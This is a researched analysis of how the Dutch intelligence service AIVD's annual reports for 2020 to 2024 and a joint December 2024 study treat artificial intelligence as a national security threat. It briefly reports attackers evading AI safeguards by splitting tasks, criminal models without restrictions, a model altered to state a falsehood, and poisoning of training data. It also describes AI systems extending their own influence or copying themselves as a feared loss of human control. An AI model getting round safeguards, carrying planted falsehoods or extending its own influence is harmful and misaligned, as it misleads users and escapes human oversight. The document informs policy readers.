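# Artificial intelligence as a security threat in the annual reports of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD

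## What the AIVD's annual report is and how to read it

The AIVD (Algemene Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst, or General Intelligence and Security Service) is the civilian intelligence and security service of the Netherlands. It works under the Minister of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, has its headquarters in Zoetermeer, near The Hague, and employs more than 2,800 people. Each spring it publishes an annual report (*jaarverslag*) on the previous calendar year. These reports are the main yearly public record of the service's views on foreign espionage, cyberattacks, extremism and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They offer little evidence because the law that requires the service to account publicly for its work also forbids it to reveal how it obtained its information.

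The reports on 2020 to 2025 cover the years in which AI that writes text and code or imitates a voice became an everyday product. A passage on AI in these reports may be only a sentence or two long, so readers need to know what kind of document it comes from.

### The service and its neighbours

Dutch law gives the AIVD six tasks, lettered a to f. The AIVD lists them in its report on 2025, published on 23 April 2026. Their exact wording is in the Eerste Kamer's *Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 20..* (2017), the Senate's print of the bill that became the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 (Wiv 2017). In plain terms, the service:

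- investigates organisations and people who give grounds for a serious suspicion that they endanger the democratic legal order, national security or other weighty interests of the state (a);
- vets people for jobs in which they could harm national security (b);
- promotes protective measures, for instance by advising ministries and vital companies on how to secure their information (c);
- gathers intelligence on other countries (d);
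- writes threat and risk analyses for the protection of people, buildings and services (e);
- checks its own records on a person or organisation when an authorised body asks (f).

AI can fall under several of these tasks. A foreign state's use of AI to break into Dutch networks falls under the a-task and the d-task, while advice to a ministry on recognising a faked voice falls under the c-task. AIVD officers have no power to investigate criminal offences, so when they find something that calls for an arrest, the service sends an official message (*ambtsbericht*) to the Public Prosecution Service, which can act on it. The service can also disrupt a threatening activity itself.

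The MIVD, the Defence Intelligence and Security Service, has parallel tasks under the Minister of Defence. It studies the armed forces of other powers, guards the security and readiness of the Dutch forces, and investigates other countries where the subject has military relevance. In practice, the work of the two services overlaps. Russian hacking, for example, concerns both, and they run joint units, share buildings and investigate many state threats together. A finding in the AIVD's annual report may therefore rest partly on the MIVD's work.

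The NCTV, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, coordinates policy and publishes its own threat assessments. It also uses the AIVD's analyses when deciding, for example, what security a threatened politician needs. All three bodies put their names to the separate December 2024 analysis of AI and national security.

### The duty to publish

Article 12 of the Wiv 2017 requires the ministers responsible for the two services to send both houses of parliament a public report before 1 May each year on how the services carried out their tasks in the past calendar year. Article 8 of the previous act, published in the official gazette of Dutch laws, has the same sentence (Staatsblad, 2002).

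The duty to report thus falls on the minister, but the account comes from the service. In the AIVD's *Beslisnota bij aanbiedingsbrieven Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), a one-page memo dated 16 April 2026, the service's director-general asks the minister to sign covering letters to the two houses and the two oversight bodies, and to have them sent with the report a week later. The minister's letter to the House of Representatives, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Heerma, 2026), uses three sentences to present the report, cite the legal duty and state that the report gives an overview of the year's areas of attention. The minister adds no view on any threat.

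Article 12 requires the report to give a complete overview of the areas the service worked on in the past year and those it will in any case work on in the current year. A report can meet this requirement by naming a subject without going into detail. The same article requires the report to leave out the means the service used in specific cases, its secret sources, and its current level of knowledge.

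This last exclusion probably matters most for AI. If the AIVD knew which language model a foreign hacking group used, and for which steps of an attack, publishing that would show the group how closely the service was watching. The AIVD (2019) wrote in its report on 2018 that its work and the law do not allow it to speak openly about its activities, even in the public annual report.

### What stays behind closed doors

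The Prime Minister and the ministers of the Interior and of Defence set the AIVD's main subjects in the *Geïntegreerde Aanwijzing*, a four-year list of research priorities for the AIVD and the MIVD that the ministers review annually. A committee of officials from five ministries first collects and ranks what the government wants to know. The list covers only the AIVD's investigations of threats (the a-task) and of other countries (the d-task). Its content is a state secret. The current list runs to the end of 2026, and the law allows the services to investigate threats that are not on it.

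The AIVD derives a year plan from this list. The plan is also secret, but parliament receives a public summary. The latest is *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), a letter of 18 December 2025 on the plans for 2026. The minister names Russia, China, criminal networks, terrorism and extremism, economic security and weapons of mass destruction as the priorities, and gives the service's budget as €544 million. The letter does not mention artificial intelligence, but this did not mean the AIVD had no interest in it. Four months later, its report on 2025 discussed AI as something that helps both attackers and defenders.

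Parliament checks the secret part of the AIVD's work through the Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services (Commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten, CIVD), whose members are leaders of parliamentary parties. The committee receives the full year plan, progress reports during the year and a secret counterpart of the annual report. In its report on 2017, the committee explained that in principle it sees only state secrets. Matters that ministers can discuss publicly go to the ordinary committee for the Interior.

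The CIVD also publishes an annual report, which gives some idea of how much happens out of sight. The CIVD's *Annual report 2024* (2025) lists 35 meetings that year, including briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine and a discussion of a Chinese hack in the Netherlands. In April 2024 the committee's members endorsed a strict reading of their duty of confidentiality. Outside the committee's annual report, they may not reveal what the services told them or what the services did not tell them. They therefore cannot tell an outsider whether a gap in the AIVD's report reflects secrecy or inattention.

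Two further bodies check that the services act lawfully. The TIB rules in advance on the use of the most intrusive powers, and the CTIVD examines, during and after an investigation, whether the services follow the law. Neither is responsible for confirming the threat judgements in the annual report.

A new act may change some of this. Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026) announced that a public consultation on it opened on 28 August 2026. The cabinet's list of decisions for that day, the Ministerraad's *Besluitenlijst van de vergadering gehouden op 28 augustus 2026* (2026), describes a law that would replace the Wiv 2017 and merge the TIB with the CTIVD. The draft text, the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, would keep the annual report and its deadline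 of 1 May. It would add a public year plan, due before 15 December, and require the ministers to publish the list of research priorities without its secret details. Readers could then compare the annual report with a public list of what the service had set out to investigate, which they cannot do for the reports on 2020 to 2025.

### Reading under these limits

The AIVD's annual reports give conclusions but mostly leave out the reasoning. A security company would publish samples of malicious code and a scholar would cite documents, but the AIVD usually gives only its judgement. A court case, a company's disclosure or the findings of a foreign service can corroborate some of its statements. For many others, the reader has only the AIVD's word. That word carries some weight, because the AIVD has access to material that nobody outside has and because the CIVD can compare the public version with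 the secret one. But the AIVD is also an interested party. Its report on 2025 describes growing threats and, a few pages later, argues that the law governing its powers needs to change. It may be right about both, but the first claim helps the case for the second.

The annual reports are also limited by their timing. An event in January 2025 could go unreported until late April 2026, almost sixteen months later, and AI changes a good deal in that time. Each report also covers a single calendar year, which splits longer trends across several reports. If the AIVD writes about AI one year and hardly mentions it the next, the threat may have receded, the service may have published on it separately, or other topics may have taken up the space. The absence of AI from a report is therefore weak evidence about the threat itself, and even weaker evidence about what the service was investigating.

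### Terms

*Generative AI* is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Intelligence services are interested in it because it reduces the skill and work needed for certain tasks, such as writing a convincing e-mail in a language the sender does not speak.

A *deepfake* is an image, sound recording or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real. *Disinformation* is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose to deceive or do harm. The two only partly overlap. A cloned voice that tricks an employee into giving up a password is a deepfake used for an intrusion, not to mislead the public, and most disinformation needs no AI. A person who passes on a false story in good faith is not spreading disinformation in this sense, so the label implies a judgement about intent.

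An *offensive cyber programme* is a state's organised capacity to spy, sabotage or influence through digital attacks. It consists of people, infrastructure, stolen passwords and knowledge of weak spots in software. AI may speed up parts of it, but a country said to have such a programme may or may not use AI. The term has legal consequences in the Netherlands because a Temporary Act, in force since 1 July 2024, aims to let the AIVD and the MIVD act faster against countries with such a programme. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties gives China, Russia and Iran as examples.

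### Two distinctions

When reading a passage on AI in these reports, it helps to identify which of three roles AI plays. It can be a technology that other states want to acquire. In that case the threat is to Dutch companies and universities, and the methods are old ones: takeovers, research partnerships with hidden conditions, recruited employees and hacking. AI can also be a tool for attackers, who use it to write malicious code or fabricate videos. Finally, defenders and the AIVD itself can use it. The AIVD makes a similar division in its report on 2025, where it describes technology in general as crown jewel, weapon and shield.

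The AIVD also uses AI itself, which is easy to overlook in a document about threats. Jacobs and Jansen (2024), two researchers at Radboud University, expected the next intelligence law to focus on AI, especially the automated analysis of bulk data. They wrote that intelligence staff no longer search for threats by hand, but use specialised software to look for patterns and anomalies in large files and streams of communication. The draft act of August 2026 would require the services to record each use of algorithms it classes as "risk applications".

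Counting how often AI appears in each report does not distinguish between these roles. A paragraph on the theft of AI research and one on AI-written phishing would both count as "AI as a threat", though the theft calls for closer checks on investment and exports and the phishing calls for better email security.

The other distinction is between what the AIVD says it observed and what it says could happen, which is a weaker claim. To take two invented sentences, "a state actor used AI-generated profiles to approach Dutch engineers" reports an event, while "AI can make such approaches more convincing" describes a possibility. The verb in the Dutch text usually shows which is meant. *Zag* (saw) and *stelde vast* (established) indicate an observation, while *kan* (can) and *maakt mogelijk* (makes possible) indicate a possibility. Claims about possibilities are also much harder to prove wrong.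 For example, a quiet election would not disprove a warning that deepfakes could disturb it.

"Attackers increasingly use AI" is worded as an observation, but it names no attacker, target or date, so an outsider can check almost nothing in it. The exclusions in Article 12 also bar the AIVD from revealing what it currently knows, which gives it reason to write "could" about something it has already seen. The verb is therefore a reliable guide to what the AIVD was prepared to assert in public that year, but much less reliable as a guide to the information it held.

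## The reports on 2020 to 2023

The AIVD wrote little about AI in its reports on 2020 to 2023. It mentioned AI as a subject it was studying, a technology that China wanted and, in the report on 2023, something that could affect cybersecurity in general. None of these passages describes an attacker using AI against the Netherlands. The AIVD gave far more space to cyberattacks and foreign influence, which it explained without mentioning AI. Those accounts show what hostile states could already do, which matters when judging later statements that AI makes such attacks easier.

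### The report on 2020

The report on 2020, published on 29 April 2021, covers the first year of the coronavirus pandemic. The AIVD does not mention AI in its sections on digital espionage, covert influence or security advice.

State actors were breaking into suppliers' networks to reach the companies or ministries they served, a method known as a supply-chain attack (p. 8). Russia did this worldwide and on a large scale. Working from home gave attackers more openings, because companies now depended on software for logging in remotely. Several states also sent e-mails that supposedly contained information about the coronavirus but were meant to steal data or install malicious software.

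Chinese actors collected personal data in bulk, including travel, passport, telephone and medical records (p. 10). A leak had revealed that China kept a database of 2.4 million influential people. According to the AIVD, China used such data partly to profile employees at organisations it wanted to hack. The AIVD later linked China's demand for data to AI in its report on 2023.

The AIVD's main example of disinformation was Russia's campaign over flight MH17, the passenger aircraft shot down over Ukraine in 2014 (p. 10). The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, spread false information about the investigation through channels such as Bonanza Media, a platform that published documents from the international investigation team. China used propaganda to praise its own response to the coronavirus and to cast doubt on the virus's origin. The AIVD mentions no faked images or voices in either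 case. This section of the report also does not discuss the parliamentary election of March 2021, which took place after the year covered but before publication.

In December 2020 the AIVD disrupted the work of two Russian intelligence officers, one of whom had built a network of sources in the Dutch high-tech sector and was interested in AI, among other subjects. In the foreword to the report (p. 2), the AIVD's director-general, Erik Akerboom, refers only to "sensitive technical knowledge". General phrases in the annual reports can therefore refer to cases that the AIVD knows involve AI.

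### The report on 2021

In its report on 2021, published on 28 April 2022, the AIVD mentions AI in only part of one sentence (p. 28). It writes that it is also studying the security risks of AI and of the internet of things, meaning everyday devices with an internet connection. It does not describe those risks or name any actor. The AIVD gives more attention in the same passage to quantum computers, which will be able to break some forms of encryption, because it had already issued a publication about them.

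The sentence appeared seven months before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted the AIVD to start working on AI.

Two other passages come close to the subject without using the term. In the section on anti-government extremism, the AIVD writes that many extremists spend much of their time online, where one-sided reading and algorithms expose them to ever more extreme messages (p. 8). The algorithms that select social media posts often use AI techniques, but the passage does not involve a hostile state, and the AIVD says only that this kind of isolation seems to harden people's views. The second passage, on the service's own methods, says that the AIVD and the MIVD were working on handling data carefully in "automated data analysis" (p. 31), a term that can include AI but does not have to.

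The AIVD also does not name AI among the technologies it says China was after. It established that China was interested in communications, space and maritime technology in 2021 (p. 18), and it singles out semiconductors in the section on economic security (p. 20).

#### The election of March 2021

The AIVD observed no targeted strategy to covertly influence the outcome of the March 2021 election (p. 18). It added that the Dutch electoral system and the way the country forms governments offer few opportunities for this. It did not explain why, but seats in the House of Representatives are divided in proportion to the national vote, and parties then negotiate a coalition. Changing a small number of votes is therefore unlikely to decide who governs.

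The finding covers only strategies aimed at the election result, and only what the service saw, so it does not rule out other interference. The AIVD also warned that trust in government had fallen in 2021, partly because of the pandemic, and that this gave other countries considerably more opportunity to meddle in Dutch politics. The AIVD does not connect the election with AI or deepfakes.

The AIVD called disinformation a "limited threat" to the Netherlands in 2021 (p. 19). There were few examples of Russian disinformation in Dutch, while some larger European countries faced considerable Russian influence activity. Language may have been part of the reason, though the AIVD does not say so. If it was, the protection was weak, since generative AI can write fluent Dutch.

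In one incident that year, the foreign affairs committee of the House of Representatives spoke with a Russian prankster who posed as a staff member of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the conversation later appeared on YouTube (p. 19). Russian government bodies had been involved in the prankster's earlier activities, and the AIVD considered it possible that they were involved again. The AIVD describes a person pretending to be someone else and does not discuss whether a deepfake was used, although that would be an obvious suspicion in such a case.

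#### Cyberattacks in 2021

China and Russia led in cyberattacks, followed by North Korea and Iran (p. 15). The AIVD believed that attackers had the advantage because these countries used thousands of hackers, who worked without regard for borders or rules. If AI can do part of that work, countries with far fewer hackers could gain some of the same advantage.

The attackers made heavy use of *zero days*, software weaknesses that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. North Korea ran several large operations from servers it had rented or hacked in the Netherlands, including one against Western cybersecurity researchers (p. 16). The AIVD called sabotage potentially the greatest digital risk to Dutch society, but thought it unlikely because most countries would treat such an attack as an act of war.

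### The report on 2022

The report on 2022, published in spring 2023, presents AI as a technology that China wants. The AIVD writes that China needs advanced technologies for its economic growth and its army, in particular key technologies such as semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. According to the AIVD, China actively seeks this knowledge abroad, mostly in the West (p. 33). China aims to become technologically independent of other countries and to have a world-class army by 2049.

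The AIVD states as fact that the Netherlands is a target and that Dutch companies, research institutions and scientists are regularly victims. It lists legal methods, such as investments, takeovers and academic cooperation, and illegitimate ones, such as espionage, insiders, covert investments and illegal exports, but gives no example involving AI. China set out its economic goals in multi-year plans, so anyone could have known without secret intelligence that it wanted this technology. The AIVD adds the claim about how China tries to get it.

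The corresponding lists a year earlier did not include AI. China may have changed what it was looking for, or the AIVD may have chosen different examples. The countermeasures in the report on 2022 are not specific to AI: screening of investments, export controls, security requirements for defence contracts and a planned framework for assessing risks to sensitive research (p. 34).

#### No mark of ChatGPT

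The AIVD's report on 2022 does not mention ChatGPT or deepfakes in its chapters on Russia, espionage and covert influence, cyberthreats or China. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of that year.

The reporting period partly explains this, but the AIVD sometimes includes important later events. It opened its report on 2021 with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022. ChatGPT was famous by the spring of 2023, so the AIVD could have mentioned it. The service may have had nothing to report yet, or may have seen no clear link with national security. A war in Europe was also a far more serious event than the release of a chatbot a few months earlier.

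#### Influence and cyberattacks in 2022

Russia said it was in an "information war" with the West. According to the AIVD, it used state media, well-known Russians, opinion makers, websites, veterans, bloggers and residents of the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where fighting began in 2014 (p. 24). Most of these are people, at least some of whom Russia had to recruit, pay or persuade. Russia aimed its covert influence mainly at larger European countries, although the AIVD warned that the effects could spill over into the Netherlands (p. 28).

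The main event in cyberspace was an attack on Albania's government networks, which Albania and other NATO members attributed to Iran. The AIVD thought it was probably the first successful state cyberattack aimed at sabotaging the government networks of a NATO member (p. 29). Attackers also worked harder to stay hidden. They increasingly used "living-off-the-land" attacks, which misuse maintenance software already on a victim's computers, so attackers do not need to bring in their own malicious software.

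Many attacks still began with spear phishing, an e-mail that tempts a particular person to open an infected link or attachment. The documents often appeared to be about Ukraine or covid (p. 30). Attackers evidently got results without generative AI, or at least the AIVD did not report that they used it.

According to the report, state actors could exploit newly disclosed weaknesses within a few days. In one case, the IT department of an intergovernmental organisation disconnected a vulnerable application on the day the weakness became public, and a state actor then tried in vain for several days to reach it (p. 30).

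### The report on 2023

In the report on 2023, published in spring 2024, AI appears in two places, the account of China's ambitions and the chapter on protecting Dutch society. Page numbers below refer to the English edition.

The AIVD writes that China has become a leader in AI and is "desperate for more data" to maintain and extend that position (p. 26). China tries to obtain technology, knowledge and data by working with Western technology companies, universities and research institutes, and through espionage, including cyber espionage. The AIVD again words this as an observation, with a named actor and AI as the technology in dispute. The new element is data, which AI systems need because they learn from large collections of examples. An organisation could therefore interest China for its records even if it does no AI research. The AIVD does not say which data China wants or whether China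 had taken any from the Netherlands for this purpose.

In the other passage, under a heading about the cyberthreats of the future, the AIVD writes that AI has "skyrocketed", especially since ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 (p. 39). It says it is looking at what AI can contribute to Dutch resilience, what risks AI brings and how to guard against them, and how to secure AI systems themselves. With the National Cyber Security Centre and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, it is also exploring what effect generative AI could have on cybersecurity in general. A summary point at the start of the chapter says that in 2023 the service investigated the opportunities and risks of AI for Dutch security (p. 36), and a highlighted line repeats the part about risks (p. 38).

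This is clearly more attention than the half-sentence in the report on 2021, but it adds very little evidence of a threat. The AIVD names no attacker or incident and gives no results from its exploration of generative AI. ChatGPT had changed what the service thought worth investigating, but the report does not show that hostile states were acting differently because of it.

#### Guidance on secure AI systems

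The same passage mentions a brochure that the AIVD released in 2023, *AI systems: develop them securely* (p. 39). The brochure describes possible attacks on AI systems and gives organisations principles for developing such systems securely.

AI systems can themselves be the target of an attack. An attacker who can tamper with the examples a system learns from may be able to make it learn mistakes, and one who understands how a finished system works may be able to design an input that it misreads. Ordinary security measures help keep intruders away from the data, but they do not stop someone from giving a misleading image to a system that is open to the public. The AIVD presents these attacks as possibilities and does not say in the annual report that anyone had carried one out in the Netherlands. Its advice was aimed at organisations that build AI, whether or not a foreign state had shown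 interest in them.

#### Cyberattacks in 2023

The chapter on cyberthreats (pp. 32–33) does not mention AI. The AIVD saw various operations worldwide that were in all likelihood ultimately aimed at sabotage. The attackers probably wanted to be able to shut things down later, for example in a conflict, rather than immediately. More countries were building offensive cyber programmes, with their own money, help from allies or commercial spyware, though the AIVD and the MIVD identified no attacks on the Netherlands by these newcomers.

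The service also frequently saw countries exploit weaknesses within hours of their disclosure, whereas in its report on 2022 it had written of days. The two statements do not measure the same thing, so they do not prove that attackers had become faster by that much. The AIVD was already describing very fast attacks in 2023 without giving AI as a cause, so speed alone is poor evidence that an attacker is using AI.

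#### The election of November 2023

The AIVD's main example of covert influence was Russia's involvement in demonstrations in the Netherlands and other Western countries against support for Ukraine (p. 27). Demonstrators received money to protest with ready-made slogans (p. 30). Other countries tried to influence political decisions, including some made by local authorities. The section on covert influence does not use the word "disinformation", and neither it nor the chapter on Russia mentions AI, deepfakes or the parliamentary election of November 2023.

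Elections come up in the section on protecting people and events, which is about threats and violence against politicians, many of whom received intimidating messages. The AIVD wrote threat assessments and analyses for parliamentary elections in 2023, as it did for diplomats and for national events such as King's Day (p. 44). For the March 2021 election, the service had stated that it saw no targeted strategy to influence the result. Its chapter on international threats in 2023 contains no such statement about the November election, so it is unclear from the chapter whether the AIVD had seen foreign interference, with or without deepfakes.

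## The report on 2024 and the separate AI analysis of December 2024

The AIVD (2025) published its report on 2024 on 24 April 2025, almost two and a half years after ChatGPT was released. The report still contains almost nothing on AI as a threat. Most of what the AIVD said publicly about the subject in 2024 is in a long study of AI and national security from December, which it wrote with the MIVD and the NCTV.

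### Two mentions in the annual report

A search of the full text for "AI" and *kunstmatige intelligentie* (artificial intelligence) finds two passages. In the first, the AIVD writes that China needs advanced knowledge because it wants a leading role in AI, robotics, quantum technology, agricultural technology and drug development (p. 32). To obtain this knowledge, China recruited Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies and carried out very advanced cyberattacks on those companies, many of them in the Netherlands. The reports on 2022 and 2023 also present AI as a technology that another state wants.

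The second passage is a box on modern technologies (p. 43). The AIVD writes that it looks ahead to technologies that could increase threats or help keep the Netherlands safe, and that it published several analyses of AI and quantum technology in 2024. It does not give their titles or findings. The AIVD's English summary of the report, *Threat against the Netherlands remains high, uncertainty regarding world order*, does not mention AI.

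Related search terms turn up little more. The report does not contain the word "deepfake". It mentions "virtual agents" (p. 58), but these are people who work undercover online. The AIVD also partly automated its security vetting, which cut the average waiting time by a week (p. 53), but it does not say whether it used AI for this.

A reader would most expect to find AI discussed in the chapter on cyber threats (pp. 34–35). The AIVD reports that the number of countries developing offensive cyber programmes rose again, and that it has risen sharply over three years. Starting a programme has become fairly easy, because advanced spyware is for sale and organisations do little to monitor phones, routers and cloud storage. Many software flaws are also publicly known, and some organisations do little or nothing to fix them. According to American government figures that the AIVD cites, two of the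 fifteen flaws that hackers exploited most in 2023 had been publicly known for at least two years.

The established cyber powers expanded as well. Chinese hackers outsourced part of their work to commercial IT companies, which supplied equipment, tools and ways to hide the origin of data traffic. The AIVD closes the chapter by warning that offensive capabilities are growing faster than defensive ones. It does not name AI as a cause, although AI is an obvious candidate, and its explanation does not depend on AI.

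The AIVD covers Russian disinformation in part of one sentence, on covert campaigns to influence public debate (p. 26). The passage on criminal networks (pp. 15–17) describes teams that follow judges, journalists and rivals with tracking equipment, and that bribe or pressure employees for personal data. The AIVD does not mention AI in either passage, and it does not discuss the European Parliament election of June 2024 anywhere in the report.

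### The joint analysis and its method

The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV published the study *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence") on 9 December 2024. It partly answers a request from parliament. Earlier that year, House of Representatives members Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024) had proposed a motion asking the government to map how AI could threaten society and the democratic legal order, and which protective measures would suit the Netherlands.

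The analysis states its main judgement twice. In the introduction, the three bodies estimate that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands (p. 5). In the conclusion, they write that AI very probably strengthens "the various existing threats" (p. 25), which is more certain but vaguer about how many threats are meant. They see AI as helping hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals do familiar things more easily, quickly, cheaply and convincingly, not as a danger in itself.

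They order the analysis by the six national security interests that the Dutch government uses in its risk assessments:

- territorial security, which includes the integrity of digital networks;
- physical safety;
- economic security;
- ecological security;
- social and political stability;
- the international legal order.

These interests have eighteen impact criteria, such as deaths, costs and damage to the democratic legal order. Analysts normally use the criteria to decide whether an event affects national security. This analysis uses the interests only to arrange its material and, according to an annex, does not establish how large a threat AI is (p. 28). The word "strengthens" therefore does not indicate whether AI makes phishing slightly or several times more dangerous, and the analysis does not show whether phishing matters more than propaganda.

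The analysis has 125 notes, which makes it much easier to check than an annual report. Most refer to newspapers, security companies, research institutes and other government publications. But little in the analysis visibly depends on the services' own intelligence, and some of the material was already old. All the dated sources in the section on cyberattacks are from 2022 or 2023.

### The threats it describes

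The three bodies cover cyberattacks, disinformation, elections, extremism, weapons, foreign suppliers and loss of human control, but the depth and certainty vary considerably by subject. Ecological security gets half a page because the bodies knew of no one deliberately using AI to damage the Dutch environment.

#### Cyberattacks

The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV write that the influence of AI on cyberattacks is "not clearly visible", although AI can facilitate existing attacks (p. 15). They also state as fact that attackers use AI, for example to write phishing e-mails or malicious software (p. 13). Both statements can be true, because a fluent e-mail does not show who or what wrote it, and attackers can use AI without getting visibly better results.

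The section describes three ways attackers can use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They can collect information on targets, and researchers had shown that ChatGPT could quickly gather details of a bank's IT system. They can write faultless phishing e-mails in languages they do not speak and imitate a particular person's style. They can also get help with malicious code, including code they could not have written themselves.

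Most AI companies build in safeguards against such requests, but attackers had got round them by splitting a task into separate steps. Criminals had also developed models without restrictions, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers offered on forums, dark-web markets and Telegram. The section mentions fully automated attacks only as something experts feared for the future, and the AIVD returned to the subject in its report on 2025. For defence, security companies were already using AI to spot unusual network traffic.

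#### Disinformation, deepfakes and elections

Generative AI can produce false but authentic-looking material cheaply and in large amounts. As an example, the analysis cites a July 2023 experiment in which researchers altered a freely available language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon (p. 20). The model otherwise worked normally, so a user would have had little reason to distrust it.

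The three bodies expected deepfake software to become easier to use and more convincing. A few seconds or minutes of recorded speech were already enough to clone a voice. They also warned that people may stop trusting genuine reports once they can no longer tell what is real. This is plausible, but they gave no measurement of this loss of trust in the Netherlands and no Dutch deepfake case.

In July 2024 the AIVD, the MIVD and the National Police helped to disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to generate fake profiles on X (p. 21). This one-sentence account is the best evidence in the analysis, because the services took part in the operation themselves and name the state, the platform and what the AI was used for. They do not say how many people the campaign reached or whether it changed anyone's views.

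The three bodies are less specific about elections. They think countries such as Russia will probably use AI to influence elections abroad, but their examples come from the United States. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone message in which Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the primary. The three bodies say the message was probably a deepfake and do not attribute it to a foreign state. Neither the annual report nor the analysis mentions the European Parliament election, although the analysis appeared six months after the vote.

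#### Extremists and criminals

The three bodies judge that al-Qaida and ISIS very probably use generative AI to make propaganda (p. 26), and that AI has probably increased the volume and reach of extremist material on social media (p. 22). But they doubt that this leads more people to radicalise or commit violence, because what moves a person to act varies greatly and does not depend on propaganda alone.

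The AI analysis of December 2024 cites manuals for using generative AI that jihadists and right-wing extremists had circulated, ISIS videos with an AI-generated newsreader, and deepfakes of cartoon characters singing Islamic texts. The annual report on 2024 discusses ISIS propaganda and skilfully edited right-wing extremist videos (pp. 10 and 20) without mentioning AI.

Criminals appear mainly as hackers and fraudsters. Neither document covers whether the drug networks and their intelligence teams used AI.

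#### Weapons

The analysis is firmest on war, stating that states' military use of AI "already" strengthens existing threats to Dutch and allied territory (p. 13). In Ukraine, AI combined information from drones and spy satellites. At least thirty countries had defence systems that could shoot down incoming missiles without a human deciding each time. China was working on drone swarms that could overload air defences. Russia had similar ambitions, but the three bodies doubted that it could catch up. They still considered Western military technology superior, but thought AI could shift the balance.

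The three bodies did not yet see a substantial threat from AI to physical safety inside the Netherlands (p. 16). They had no indications that military AI was reaching terrorists or criminals. They cited conflicting evidence on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that the language models of the time could not help to make biological weapons, but another group had used generative AI to design working proteins that do not exist in nature. The three bodies therefore did not rule out this risk.

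#### Foreign suppliers

Europe depends largely on American and Chinese companies for the newest AI software, and the three bodies see two dangers in this dependence (pp. 17–18). The first is that a supplier could use its position to resist Dutch demands, for instance on privacy or free speech. They cite the conflict between X and Brazil's Supreme Court as an example of a company disputing a state's view of democratic freedoms. The second is that a foreign government could use its control over a supplier. Chinese intelligence services can force companies to cooperate, which could give them business secrets, or personal data they could use to put pressure on emigrants. In the most extreme case, a foreign state could sabotage vital processes that run on its AI. The analysis presents these dangers as possibilities and contains no Dutch case.

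#### Loss of human control

The three bodies gave loss of control one paragraph (p. 27), although the motion had explicitly raised it. Some experts fear that AI systems could take control from people, either because people leave more and more decisions to them or the systems try to extend their own influence. The three bodies wrote that no existing system could survive and copy itself independently, but that recent research, which they did not name, showed that new models could perform some of the relevant tasks. They called the idea controversial and considered it very unlikely to affect national security. They expected malicious people to determine most of AI's influence in the coming years.

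### Why the annual report is so quiet about AI

One explanation is that the AIVD had moved the subject to separate publications, as the box on page 43 suggests. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota aanbiedingsbrief analyse van het effect van AI op de nationale veiligheid* (2024), a memo advising the minister to send the joint analysis to parliament, is consistent with this. In it, officials describe the analysis as a way to inform a broad public and as a partial answer to the motion.

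The AIVD had also published *Generatieve AI* with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) in October 2024, probably as a result of the exploration mentioned in its report on 2023. The two organisations expected generative AI to change cybersecurity so much that cybersecurity would need a new approach. Computable's *AIVD en RDI presenteren model voor risicoanalyse gen-AI* (2024) describes their model, which distinguishes attacks on generative AI, attacks with it, defence of it and defence with it. The AIVD's 2023 guidance on secure AI systems had already dealt with attacks on AI and defence of it.

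The AIVD could have discussed the separate AI analysis in its report on 2024, as it did with *Over de grens*. That study, which the AIVD and the NCTV also published in 2024, examines how foreign states interfere in migrant communities. The AIVD gives its title in the annual report and discusses its findings in several paragraphs (p. 30).

The other explanation is that the AIVD had few cases to report. An annual report is mainly about the events of one year, while much of the joint analysis is about what AI makes possible. The analysis found no clear influence of AI on cyberattacks, and most of its examples come from abroad and from published sources. If the AIVD knew of little more, it had little to add to a chapter on the cyberattacks of 2024. It may also have known of cases that it could not reveal.

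The annual report may have left out the Russian campaign on X for lack of space. Its chapter on Russia is mostly about firebombs, arson and damaged cables, and fake profiles may have seemed minor beside them. Neither a shortage of cases nor secrecy explains the omission well, because the campaign was a case from 2024 and the AIVD had already announced it that July. For cyberattacks, a shortage of visible cases is the better explanation, because the joint analysis says that AI's influence was hard to see.

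### How the government used the analysis

In *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, Van Weel (2024) presented the joint analysis to the House of Representatives on 9 December 2024. The minister repeated the conclusion that AI very probably strengthens existing threats and added that AI also offers opportunities for protection. The findings were to play a part in a "possible change of course" in the Security Strategy for the Kingdom of the Netherlands. This promised little, and the analysis recommends no measures, although the motion had called for them.

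A year later ministers used the analysis to argue for a more active foreign policy on AI. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter of 12 December 2025, they wrote that the AIVD, the MIVD and the NCTV had "established" (*vastgesteld*) that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats. The three bodies had called this their estimate (*inschatting*). The ministers kept "probably", but "established" makes the forecast sound like a finding. They also left out that the analysis does not measure the threat and that AI's influence on cyberattacks was not clearly visible.

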